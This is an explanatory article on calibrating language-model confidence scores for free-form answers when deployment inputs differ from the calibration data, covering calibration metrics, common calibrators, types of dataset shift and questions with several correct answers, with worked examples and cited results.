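# Confidence calibration of open-ended generation when deployment inputs differ from the calibration data

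## Confidence scores, calibrators and the assumption that inputs stay the same

A language model's answers read much the same whether they are right or wrong, so researchers give each answer a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. Calibration is a stricter property. It requires, for example, that 70 per cent of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are correct. Raw scores are seldom calibrated, so developers collect a calibration set of questions with graded model answers. They use it to fit a calibrator, a small function that turns raw scores into probabilities. The questions users ask later come from the deployment distribution, which may not resemble the calibration set.

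A calibrated probability is useful because people can act on it. A help desk can automatically send every answer rated above 0.9, pass the rest to staff, and expect fewer than one in ten of the automatic answers to be wrong.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a language model answers the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" with "George Eliot". Language models write in tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. Suppose the model gave "George" a probability of 0.81, and gave "Eliot" a probability of almost 1 once "George" was written. The square root of the product, 0.90, can serve as the confidence score.

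Next, a correctness function compares the reply with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, describe this pipeline for generated answers to mathematical questions. Their function can be an exact match, a test of equivalent meaning or a second language model acting as judge. The choice matters because an open-ended answer can be correct in many forms. If the reference answer is "George Eliot", for example, the reply "Mary Ann Evans" names the same novelist but fails an exact match. The pipeline's final probability is therefore, strictly, the probability that the reply passes the chosen correctness function.

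After several hundred such questions, the developer has a list of scores, each paired with a grade. If 60 per cent of the answers scoring near 0.90 were correct, the calibrator should map 0.90 to about 0.60. In deployment there is usually no reference answer to grade against, so the user has to rely on the 0.60 without being able to check it.

Token probabilities are the easiest confidence scores to get, since the model computes them anyway, but they measure how likely the text is rather than how likely it is to be true. Once a model has made a mistake in its working, it may give the wrong final number a probability close to 1. Ma and colleagues tested five models on three sets of maths problems, and in all 15 pairings the average probability over the whole response had a lower calibration error than the average over the final answer alone. A developer can also ask the model to state its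 confidence as a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had models answer a factual question and then, in a separate step, state a confidence from 0 to 99. The stated confidence was far too high. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of free-form factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Developers can also get a confidence score by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much they agree. This assumes that a model without a firm answer will produce varied ones. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that this method works without access to the model's internals but takes a lot of computation. A probe, which does need that access, is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's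 internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct.

### Measuring calibration on ten answers

Write S for the raw score, Y for the grade (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and g for the calibrator. The calibrator's output is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | g(S) = q) = q, for every q between 0 and 1.

This is a statement about groups of answers, and it does not determine whether any single answer rated 0.6 is right. It also depends on which questions are in the group. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration using a probability over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a calibrator is calibrated for a particular mix of questions.

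No finite sample has enough answers at each exact value of q to check the condition directly. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the bins' sizes:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

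where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Here are ten invented answers in bins of width 0.2, with the grade of each in brackets. The two lowest bins are empty.

| Bin | Confidence (grade) | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98 (1), 0.94 (1), 0.92 (0), 0.88 (1), 0.83 (0) | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.75 (1), 0.70 (0), 0.65 (0) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
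| 0.4–0.6 | 0.55 (0), 0.45 (1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0, or about 0.27. With bins of width 0.1, the same ten answers give an ECE of 0.43. Geng and colleagues list this sensitivity to bin width among the measure's drawbacks. The effect is extreme with ten answers and milder with thousands, but it is a reason to be wary of comparing ECE figures across papers that bin differently.

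The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the grade y:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

For the ten answers it comes to 0.31. Replacing every confidence with 0.5, the overall accuracy, lowers the ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.25, but the scores can then no longer distinguish one answer from another. The AUROC measures this ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. In the table, the correct answer has the higher score in 17 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.68. With a constant score of 0.5, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful.

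### Three common calibrators

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of the score, logit(c) = log(c / (1 − c)), and return to a probability through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For a single confidence number c the formulas are:

Temperature scaling: g(c) = σ(logit(c) / T), with T > 0

Platt scaling: g(c) = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

The developer chooses T, or a and b, so that the outputs fit the grades in the calibration set as well as possible. The *Middlemarch* score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 also takes the square root, then multiplies the odds by e^b. With b = −0.69, this halves the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.60.

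For weak models, the shift can determine whether the correction works, because dividing by T can pull a score of 0.90 down towards 0.5 but never past it. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that if every stated confidence is above 0.5 and the model's accuracy is below 0.5, the ECE after temperature scaling stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy, whatever the temperature. In Shen's tests of eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, eight of the 22 pairings hit this lower bound. For Gemma3-1B on school science questions, the ECE was 0.687 before any correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also reports that temperature scaling was generally ineffective for that task, and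 notes that temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling in which the shift b is 0.

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective, but they studied classifiers with K possible classes. In that setting, the temperature divides a whole vector of class scores, and a very high temperature pushes the confidence towards a floor of 1/K, or 0.01 with a hundred classes. A free-form answer has no short list of classes, so a developer who has only one confidence number per answer is limited to a floor of one half.

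Isotonic regression fits a step function to the grades without assuming a formula. Among the step functions that never fall as the score rises, it chooses the one with the smallest squared error. On the ten answers above, it assigns 0.25 to scores up to 0.70, 0.5 to scores from 0.75 to 0.92, and 1.0 to scores of 0.94 and over. This fit is perfectly calibrated on those ten answers but unreliable for new ones, because two correct answers don't justify certainty. The standard practice is therefore to measure calibration on graded answers not used in the fitting.

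The choice between these methods also affects ranking. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope a, are strictly increasing, so they leave the order of the answers and the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression creates ties; in Shen's experiments it merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, which leaves fewer possible thresholds for passing answers to a human.

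When the test questions come from the same benchmark as the calibration set, a calibrator can greatly reduce calibration error. Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, a set of difficult arithmetic word problems, and it answered 35 per cent correctly. The probability of its final-answer tokens had an ECE of 0.622. Isotonic regression reduced this to 0.064, and temperature scaling, applied to the tokens themselves, reduced it to 0.091. Fifty graded examples were enough for a substantial improvement.

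Some calibrators take more than a confidence score as input. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) trained a separate, smaller language model to predict the probability that an answer is correct from the text of the question and answer. They used the share of correct answers within a cluster of similar questions as the training target, which gave better calibration than using whether each answer was right or wrong. The training set for general-knowledge questions had 12,000 examples.

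### One distribution, and three ways to leave it

All of these methods assume that the calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution, or P_cal(X, Y) = P_dep(X, Y), where X is the input, Y is the grade, and "cal" and "dep" stand for calibration and deployment. Guo and colleagues state this assumption for their training, validation and test data before describing any calibrator. Methods with stronger guarantees also need it. Shen uses 200 graded questions to compute an upper bound on the error rate of the answers above a threshold. The bound is valid with 95 per cent confidence, but the proof requires deployment questions to be independent draws from the calibration distribution. Conformal prediction, which sets a threshold so that sets of answers contain the truth at a chosen rate, assumes a closely related condition.

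Statisticians use the term "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions of the calibration and deployment data. They classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes and which part stays the same.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the chance of a correct answer to each given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Suppose a developer fits the calibrator on questions about famous novels, but users mostly ask about little-known ones. The model is as likely as before to answer a given question about *Middlemarch* correctly, but users ask that question less often.

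**Conditional shift**, which much of the literature calls concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X). It can happen when users ask the same questions but the provider replaces the model, or the developer replaces a lenient judge with exact match, which rejects "Mary Ann Evans" when the reference answer is "George Eliot". It can also happen when facts change, as when a country gets a new prime minister and last year's correct answer becomes wrong. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a similar example from radiology, where certain cloudy patches on a chest X-ray that indicated bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might be labelled COVID-19 afterwards.

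In question answering, **label shift** means that the overall share of correct answers, P(Y), changes while the distribution of inputs within the correct and incorrect groups, P(X | Y), stays the same. A developer can cause it by accident. Errors are scarce when a model is good, so a developer may build a calibration set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and Ma and colleagues suggest sampling that favours errors to reduce the amount of grading. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time in deployment, the balanced calibration set and the deployment distribution differ only by a label shift. Label shift is also the simplest kind to correct. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to adjust the probabilities with Bayes' theorem once the new share is known. Conditional shift is generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown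 way.

Real changes can mix all three, and the data may not show which are present. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), no one can tell covariate shift from label shift using data alone. Anyone who picks a correction designed for one of them is therefore assuming that shift is the cause.

### The record with classifiers

Researchers measured the effect of shift on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, well before they turned to generated text. In the standard reference, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on images distorted in 16 ways at five strengths each. Accuracy fell and calibration worsened as the distortions grew. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, kept the ECE low under mild distortion, but the ECE rose significantly under strong distortion.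 On ad-click data with some input features scrambled, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no calibrator.

Their evidence on text is more indirect. They trained a classifier on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts from ten others. None of its labels could be correct for those posts, so they could measure only how confident its predictions were. Temperature scaling did not appear to lower that confidence much.

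Synthetic distortions may be a poor guide to the changes that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later studied natural shifts in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, training 420 models on eight tasks in which the shift came from sources such as a different hospital scanner, a new staining protocol or another region. Calibrators designed for shift did not reliably beat simple ones. Adding a small number of unrelated images, pictures of textures, to the calibration set helped single models, and plain temperature scaling then did at least as well as a method designed for shift. However, on several of the tasks, the calibrators that did best on shifted images had a higher calibration error on unshifted ones.

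## Why a calibrator fails when the mix of inputs changes

A calibrator learns the average accuracy at each confidence score. Many different questions share the same score, so this average depends on how often each one comes up. Covariate shift changes only those frequencies, but that can change the average and make the calibrator inaccurate.

### The average behind each score

Take all the inputs that receive the score s. By the law of total probability, the share of correct answers among them is

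P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σ_x P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = s) · P(X = x | S = s).

The model and the scoring method are fixed, so the input determines the score. Anyone who knows x learns nothing more from s, and the first factor loses its second condition:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σ_x P(Y = 1 | X = x) · P(X = x | S = s).

The last step needs care when the model samples its answers, because the same question can then receive several scores. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) require the score to be a fixed function of the complete input, including any random seed.

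A perfect calibrator outputs the left side of the identity at score s. Covariate shift doesn't change the first factor on the right, but it can change the second, which is the mix of inputs at that score. When that mix changes, the calibrator's original output is no longer correct.

Suppose a developer has a calibration set with two kinds of question, about common entities (famous novels, say) and about rare ones. Among answers with a score of 0.8, the model is right 90 per cent of the time on common entities and 40 per cent of the time on rare ones. In the calibration set, 80 per cent of the answers with this score are about common entities. In deployment, only 30 per cent are. The accuracy at a score of 0.8 is then:

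Calibration set: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80

Deployment: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.55

The calibrator correctly learned to leave 0.8 unchanged. A help desk that relies on the calibrator now expects 20 wrong answers per 100 answers with this score but gets 45. The error of 0.25 is the difference in accuracy between the two groups (0.5) times the change in their shares (also 0.5), so it disappears if either is zero.

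Accuracy at a given score depends on the mix of questions that receive that score, which can differ from the mix in deployment as a whole. Suppose 70 per cent of all deployment questions are about rare entities, but a question about a common entity is three times as likely to score 0.8. Rare entities then make up 0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.3), or 44 per cent, of the answers at that score, and the accuracy there is 0.68. A score that tends to be lower for rare entities therefore offsets part of the shift.

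### How much a good average can hide

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a calibrated score of 0.7 that covers one region of inputs with an accuracy of 0.6 and another with 0.8. They measure this spread with the grouping loss, which for the Brier score is the variance of P(Y = 1 | X) among inputs with the same score. It is one of three parts into which the expected Brier score divides. The calibration loss is the squared gap between the output and the average accuracy at that score, and the irreducible loss is the uncertainty that would remain if the accuracy for each input were known. For the answers with a score of 0.8 in the example, treating accuracy as constant within each kind of entity, the parts are:

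| Part of the Brier score | Calibration mix | Deployment mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Grouping loss | 0.04 | 0.0525 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.12 | 0.195 |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Checking calibration on the source data would not reveal the problem, because the calibration loss there is zero. The grouping loss is a warning sign, but a weak one when the vulnerable group is small. If rare entities made up only 2 per cent of the calibration answers at this score, the grouping loss would be 0.005, but accuracy would still fall to 0.40 if every deployment question were about a rare entity.

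Confidence in free-form answers can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups of questions. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured confidence in each answer by its agreement with other sampled answers. Confidence was close to accuracy over the whole test set, but it was less well calibrated for little-known people than for famous ones. The differences by nationality were larger, with calibration satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Chen and colleagues' lower bound on the grouping loss for these answers was only 0.002. They compared groups within one test set and did not observe a deployment, but a service whose users asked mainly about Indian and Chinese people could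 not rely on the good overall calibration.

A score can also be too high for some inputs and too low for others, so that the errors cancel when the inputs are pooled. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a score that is too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states, but perfectly calibrated over the two together. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched for groups of inputs with hidden miscalibration, without naming the groups in advance. They tested 12 models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset pairs, calibration error in the worst group was at least 0.06 higher than overall, and that group held 41 per cent of the test examples on average. In other pairs the model was about equally overconfident on all inputs, so a change in the mix would affect its calibration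 less. The datasets contained multiple-choice questions and human preferences between two responses, so hidden miscalibration may be more or less common in open-ended answers.

A score that hardly varies is the worst case, because the calibrator then gives nearly all inputs about the same probability, and any change in overall accuracy becomes a calibration error. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had four models recommend films, local businesses or toys and state their confidence. A recommendation counted as correct if the item existed in the catalogue. Across the twelve model-catalogue pairings, mean confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of real items ranged from 39 to 99 per cent. A calibrator fitted on the film recommendations would have mapped typical scores to nearly 1, but on toys, between 49 and 61 per cent of the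 recommended items did not exist.

Ravikumar also divided users by the popularity of an item they were known to have chosen. For toys, Mistral Large's share of real items was 52.1 per cent for users with popular choices and 28.2 per cent for users with obscure ones, at almost the same confidence. The pattern was reversed in the multiple-choice tests of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), where accuracy was 0.45 when models chose a little-known option and 0.03 when they chose a highly popular one, while mean confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 throughout. A developer therefore can't tell from popularity alone which way the calibrator will err.

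### When calibration survives

The identity also determines exactly when covariate shift does no damage. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, call this the expectation consistency condition. It requires, for every score s, that

Let X be the input, S the confidence score, and Y = 1 a correct answer. Suppose the mix of inputs changes in deployment, but the model's chance of answering each input correctly, P(Y = 1 | X = x), does not. A calibrator that was accurate at score s on the calibration data stays accurate there only if the inputs that receive that score have the same average accuracy under both mixes: Σ_x P(Y = 1 | X = x) · P_cal(X = x | S = s) = Σ_x P(Y = 1 | X = x) · P_dep(X = x | S = s).

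By the identity, the left side is the accuracy at score s in the calibration distribution, and the right side is the accuracy at the same score in deployment. P(Y | S) therefore stays the same under covariate shift if and only if the condition holds. This is much weaker than requiring the same inputs in calibration and deployment, since only the average accuracy at each score has to match.

Dong and colleagues illustrate it with an input x that is a single number. In the source, x follows a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and variance 1, and in the target the mean is +0.5. The score and the chance of a correct label are, for x between −2 and 2,

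S = 1 − 0.25x² and P(Y = 1 | X = x) = 1 − 0.5|x|.

A score of 0.75 can come from x = −1 or x = 1. In the source, 73 per cent of the inputs with this score are at −1, and in the target only 27 per cent are. But the chance of a correct label is 0.5 at both points, so labels with this score are correct half the time in both domains. The same symmetry holds at every other score, so the raw score, which is badly calibrated in the source, is exactly as badly calibrated in the target. A calibrator that learned the true curve, 1 − √(1 − s) for a score s, from source data would work equally well on the target.

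The 80/20 example has no such symmetry. With two groups of unequal accuracy, the condition holds only if their shares at the score stay the same. With three groups, changes in share can cancel. For example, the average stays the same if groups with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.4 each lose ten percentage points of share to a group with an accuracy of 0.65. A change in what users ask about seems unlikely to cancel this neatly at every score. It is more dependable to use a score that already captures most of what makes questions easy or hard, so that inputs with the same score have similar accuracies.

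Real shifts between image collections can greatly increase calibration error. Dong and colleagues trained classifiers to be calibrated on source images, then compared their ECE on source and target images. ECE rose from 0.015 to 0.16 on handwritten digits from a new collection, and from 0.015 to 0.56 when a classifier trained on photographs received sketches.

Checking the condition directly requires the accuracy on deployment inputs, which is unknown. Dong and colleagues estimate this accuracy with an additional classifier trained on source labels, and base a training loss on the estimate. Such a method depends on P(Y | X) staying fixed. Afrin and Shihab prove that unlabelled deployment data can't guarantee calibration without some assumption of this kind.

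### A calibrator too simple for the true curve

Even a calibrator that fits the source data perfectly becomes inaccurate when the mix of inputs at a given score changes. If that mix and P(Y | S) stay the same in deployment, the calibrator can still fail when its formula can't match the true curve. It then fits best at the scores that are common in the calibration set, but other scores may be common in deployment.

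Platt scaling, for instance, has only two parameters. Suppose the calibration answers have three possible scores:

| Raw score | Share of calibration answers | True accuracy | Best Platt fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 49.5% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 49.5% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The ECE on the source is about 0.01, because the one large error affects one answer in a hundred. If deployment questions are harder and every answer scores 0.5, the ECE is 0.20. The table shows the fit Platt scaling would reach with unlimited data, so grading more answers from the same source would not improve it. Isotonic regression would find the correct 0.45 with enough examples, since the true accuracy rises with the score and a step function can follow that rise.

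Statisticians call a family of functions well specified if it contains the true one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems with well-specified families, an ordinary fit on source data finds the best predictor for the target. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) describes the case where the family does not contain the true function, and the best function for the source may do poorly on the target. These results apply to a calibrator only if P(Y | S) is unchanged, because the score S is its only input. When the mix of inputs within a score level has changed, the deployment curve is a different function from the source curve, and a flexible calibrator will only learn the source curve more accurately.

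Afrin and Shihab used a controlled test to isolate the effect of a poor fit. They took real scores that language models had given to other models' answers, and generated artificial grades to go with them. The chance of a correct grade was 0.75 below the median score and 0.25 above it, in both the source and the target. They then made high scores more common in the source and low scores more common in the target. Their version of Platt scaling can't slope downwards, so it could not represent this curve. Fitted on the source, it had a Brier score of 0.324 on the target. Giving more weight to source examples that resembled the target reduced this to 0.256. The exact curve would have scored 0.1875 (0.75 × 0.25), so the weighting improved the fit at the scores common in the target but did not remove the misfit.

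An ordinary calibration check can miss a poorly fitting calibrator even on source data. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that Platt scaling forces the curve into a sigmoid shape, and shows a neural network for which it made calibration worse in several ranges of scores. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) argues that Platt and temperature scaling are less calibrated than reported, because opposite errors within a bin cancel out.

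### Too few examples at the scores deployment produces

A flexible calibrator has to learn the accuracy at each score from examples with similar scores. If the true accuracy is 0.5, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.02 for 500 answers. A calibration set can be large overall and still have only a handful of answers in the score range that matters.

A developer who calibrates on a typical mix of inputs and then deploys the model on harder tasks may find many scores in a range that the calibration set barely covers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88 per cent across all question sets, but only 34.2 per cent on the hardest level of one set. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that a reasoning model's stated confidence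 was concentrated at the extremes, as was the probability it gave to "true" when asked to verify its answer. The share of 16 sampled answers that agreed covered the whole range, so a developer using that score can at least collect examples at intermediate values.

A simple calibrator can also fail when its calibration set is small. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on 24 graded answers at a time, and the slope fell below 0.01 in 20.3 per cent of the fits. They attribute this to source sets in which nearly all the answers were correct or nearly all were wrong. With a slope so close to zero, the calibrator gives almost every answer the same probability, whatever its score.

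If the calibration set has no answers with scores in some range, the calibrator has to extrapolate there. Platt scaling continues along its sigmoid curve, while standard implementations of isotonic regression repeat the value at the nearest end of the observed range. The calibration set has no evidence about which is closer to the truth.

The right remedy depends on why the calibrator fails. More graded answers from the same source help with thin coverage, provided the source produces the relevant scores. A more flexible calibrator reduces misfit, but it makes thin coverage a bigger problem because it needs more examples at every score. Neither remedy helps when the mix of inputs within a score level has changed. Fixing that requires information about the deployment inputs or a score that better separates easy questions from hard ones.

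### Why good ranking is no evidence of calibration

A developer may be reassured to find that correct answers still tend to score higher than incorrect ones in deployment. Afrin and Shihab prove that this result has no bearing on whether the calibrator is right. In symbols, with S⁺ and S⁻ for the scores of a random correct and a random incorrect answer from the same domain, the AUROC is

AUROC(S) = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · P(S⁺ = S⁻).

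If g is strictly increasing, then g(S⁺) > g(S⁻) exactly when S⁺ > S⁻, and g(S⁺) = g(S⁻) exactly when S⁺ = S⁻. Applying g to the scores therefore doesn't change the probability that S⁺ > S⁻ or the probability that S⁺ = S⁻, so the AUROC stays the same.

The proof requires only that g be strictly increasing. So a perfect calibrator for the deployment distribution has the same AUROC as one that doubles the odds of every answer or squeezes all probabilities into the range from 0.98 to 0.99. In Afrin and Shihab's tests on new tasks, the raw scores had an average AUROC of 0.611 and an ECE of 0.393. Temperature scaling left the AUROC at 0.611 but reduced the ECE to 0.281 when fitted on a different task and to 0.254 when fitted on 16 graded answers from the new task.

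A model's confidence can rank its answers well even when the probabilities are far from accurate. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on diagnosing rare diseases. For ultra-rare diseases, the stated confidence of a 32-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.905, but its ECE was 0.73, up from 0.42 for less rare diseases. A hospital could have used that confidence to decide which diagnoses to review first, but not to estimate how many were wrong.

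An increasing calibrator preserves the ranking of answers within a domain, but how well the raw score ranks them can change between domains. In the same study, the AUROC of the model's average token log-probability fell from 0.79 on less rare diseases to 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. No increasing calibrator can correct that reversed ranking. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a fast method for estimating a model's uncertainty without access to its internals, reports a milder case. On subject areas left out of training, Platt scaling with about 100 new labels reduced the ECE to 0.050 but did not recover the ranking ability lost on those areas.

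The result also assumes a single calibrator for all answers. In the 80/20 example, no function of the score can separate the answers that score 0.8. For those answers, a calibrator that also took the kind of entity as input could output 0.9 for common entities and 0.4 for rare ones. It would correctly rank answers about common entities higher, and these outputs would stay correct under any mix of the two groups, as long as the accuracy within each group stayed the same.

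## What free-form answers add to the problem

Covariate shift requires that each input keep the same chance of a correct answer. With free-form answers, that chance depends on which of many possible texts the model writes and how a grader scores it. Both can change even if users keep asking the same questions.

### The prompt, the answer and the grader

Write x for the prompt and a for a possible answer. The chance of a correct answer is a sum over everything the model might write:

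P(correct | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) · P(correct | x, a).

The chance that a free-form answer is marked correct depends on how often the model gives each answer and which answers the grader accepts. How often it gives each answer depends on the model and its decoding settings, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" with "George Eliot" 60 per cent of the time, "Mary Ann Evans" 20 per cent and "Jane Austen" 20 per cent. If the grader accepts both names for Eliot, the chance of a correct mark is 0.80. If the developer raises the sampling temperature and the shares become 45, 20 and 35 per cent, the chance falls to 0.65. If the developer instead keeps the old temperature but switches to a grader that accepts only an exact match for "George Eliot", it falls to 0.60.

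Whether such a change is a covariate shift depends on what counts as the input:

| What changes | Input is the prompt | Input is the prompt and answer together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which prompts users send | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| The model or its decoding settings | Conditional shift | Covariate shift |
| The grader | Conditional shift | Conditional shift |

A new model changes how often each answer to a question appears, but a wrong answer such as "Jane Austen" is still wrong. A change of model is therefore a covariate shift when the answer is treated as part of the input.

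Calibration can fail even when this wider definition is met. If the grader is consistent, P(correct | x, a) is always 0 or 1, so changing the model cannot alter it. But the accuracy at a given score is an average over the prompt-answer pairs that receive that score, and a new model can change that mix completely. It may also write answers that the old model almost never wrote, so the calibration set contains nothing like them.

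The score also has to stay the same function of the prompt and answer. A separate model that reads both texts, like the one Ulmer and colleagues trained, meets this requirement. If the score uses the generating model's token probabilities, replacing that model changes the function, because the new model assigns different probabilities to the same text. A calibrator fitted on the old model's token probabilities could therefore fail even if every question and answer stayed the same.

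A change of model can affect accuracy and ranking in opposite directions. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained to reason before answering, on long answers that a program could check piece by piece. The share of correct pieces was about 78 per cent higher, in relative terms, for the reasoning models. Their ECE was lower, which Amit and colleagues attributed to the higher accuracy after a statistical analysis. Their AUROC, which measures ranking, was worse. The main results put the drop at 23.3 per cent and an appendix gives a median of about 5 per cent, so the direction is better established than the size. Amit and colleagues fitted a new calibrator for each model and did not test how an old one would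 perform after an upgrade.

### Questions with several right answers

A model that has learned several right answers to a question will spread its probability over them. Asked to name a novel by George Eliot, it might give *Middlemarch* a probability of 0.35, *Silas Marner* 0.25, *The Mill on the Floss* 0.20, *Adam Bede* 0.15 and *Emma*, which is by Jane Austen, 0.05. Its top answer gets only 0.35, although it names a correct novel 95 per cent of the time. Asked when an obscure novel came out, the same model might give its top answer 0.35 because it has not learned the date. A calibrator whose only input is the top probability will assign both answers the same confidence. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, describe this as a difference between classification and generation, because in generation a low top probability may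 mean that the model has found several good answers.

The number of valid answers is a property of the question. If users ask more "name one" questions, which can have many valid answers, than the calibration set contains, and the model and grader stay the same, the change is a covariate shift in the strict sense. This shift harms calibration because it changes the mix of answers that share a confidence score but differ greatly in accuracy.

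Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured the effect with 12,000 factual questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. They built the questions from shared templates, such as a request to name one winner of an award within a range of years, and changed details such as the range to vary the number of answers. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-70B, in per cent:

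| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rose with the number of correct answers a question had, while all three kinds of confidence fell. Agreement was 3 points above accuracy on single-answer questions and 26 points below it on six-answer questions. A developer who checked agreement only on single-answer questions would have found it close to accuracy on average and might have lowered it slightly, which would have increased the error on six-answer questions. Stated confidence was far too high throughout, so the gap between it and accuracy narrowed as the number of correct answers rose.

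The effect was stronger in the larger model. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the valid answers and so alternate among them. If they are right, replacing a small model with a large one could make agreement a worse guide to accuracy on these questions.

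Several proposed scores look beyond the top answer. Flores and colleagues generate the 100 most probable sequences and compute either of two quantities:

Ratio = p₁ / p_k

Tail thinness = Σ p_i²

Here p₁ is the probability of the best sequence and p_k is the probability of the k-th best, with k tuned on validation data. Tail thinness uses probabilities normalised to add up to 1. A model that has found four good answers gives each of them far more probability than the tenth-best sequence, so the ratio stays high. If the model can't tell good answers from bad ones, it spreads its probability evenly and the ratio is close to 1.

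Flores and colleagues tested these scores on translation, question answering and summarisation with two small models, BART and Flan-T5. For Russian-to-English translation with BART, the rank correlation between confidence and output quality was 0.78 for tail thinness and 0.53 for average token probability. On one set of news summaries, it was only 0.10 for tail thinness and 0.30 for the best alternative. The researchers call this correlation "calibration", so their results measure how well the scores rank outputs and do not show that any score matches accuracy.

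Wang and colleagues instead add up the generation probabilities of several sampled answers. In their tests, this worked better than existing methods on questions with mixed numbers of answers and still worked well on single-answer questions. A weakness of both approaches is that the probabilities alone don't show how many right answers a question has. A model that splits its probability between two candidates for a single right answer can produce the same probabilities as a model that has learned two right answers.

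### Grouping answers by meaning

Different wordings of the same answer split its probability, as with "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans". A common remedy is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and measure how much the samples agree. Semantic entropy, a widely used score of this kind, is low when most of the probability falls in one group.

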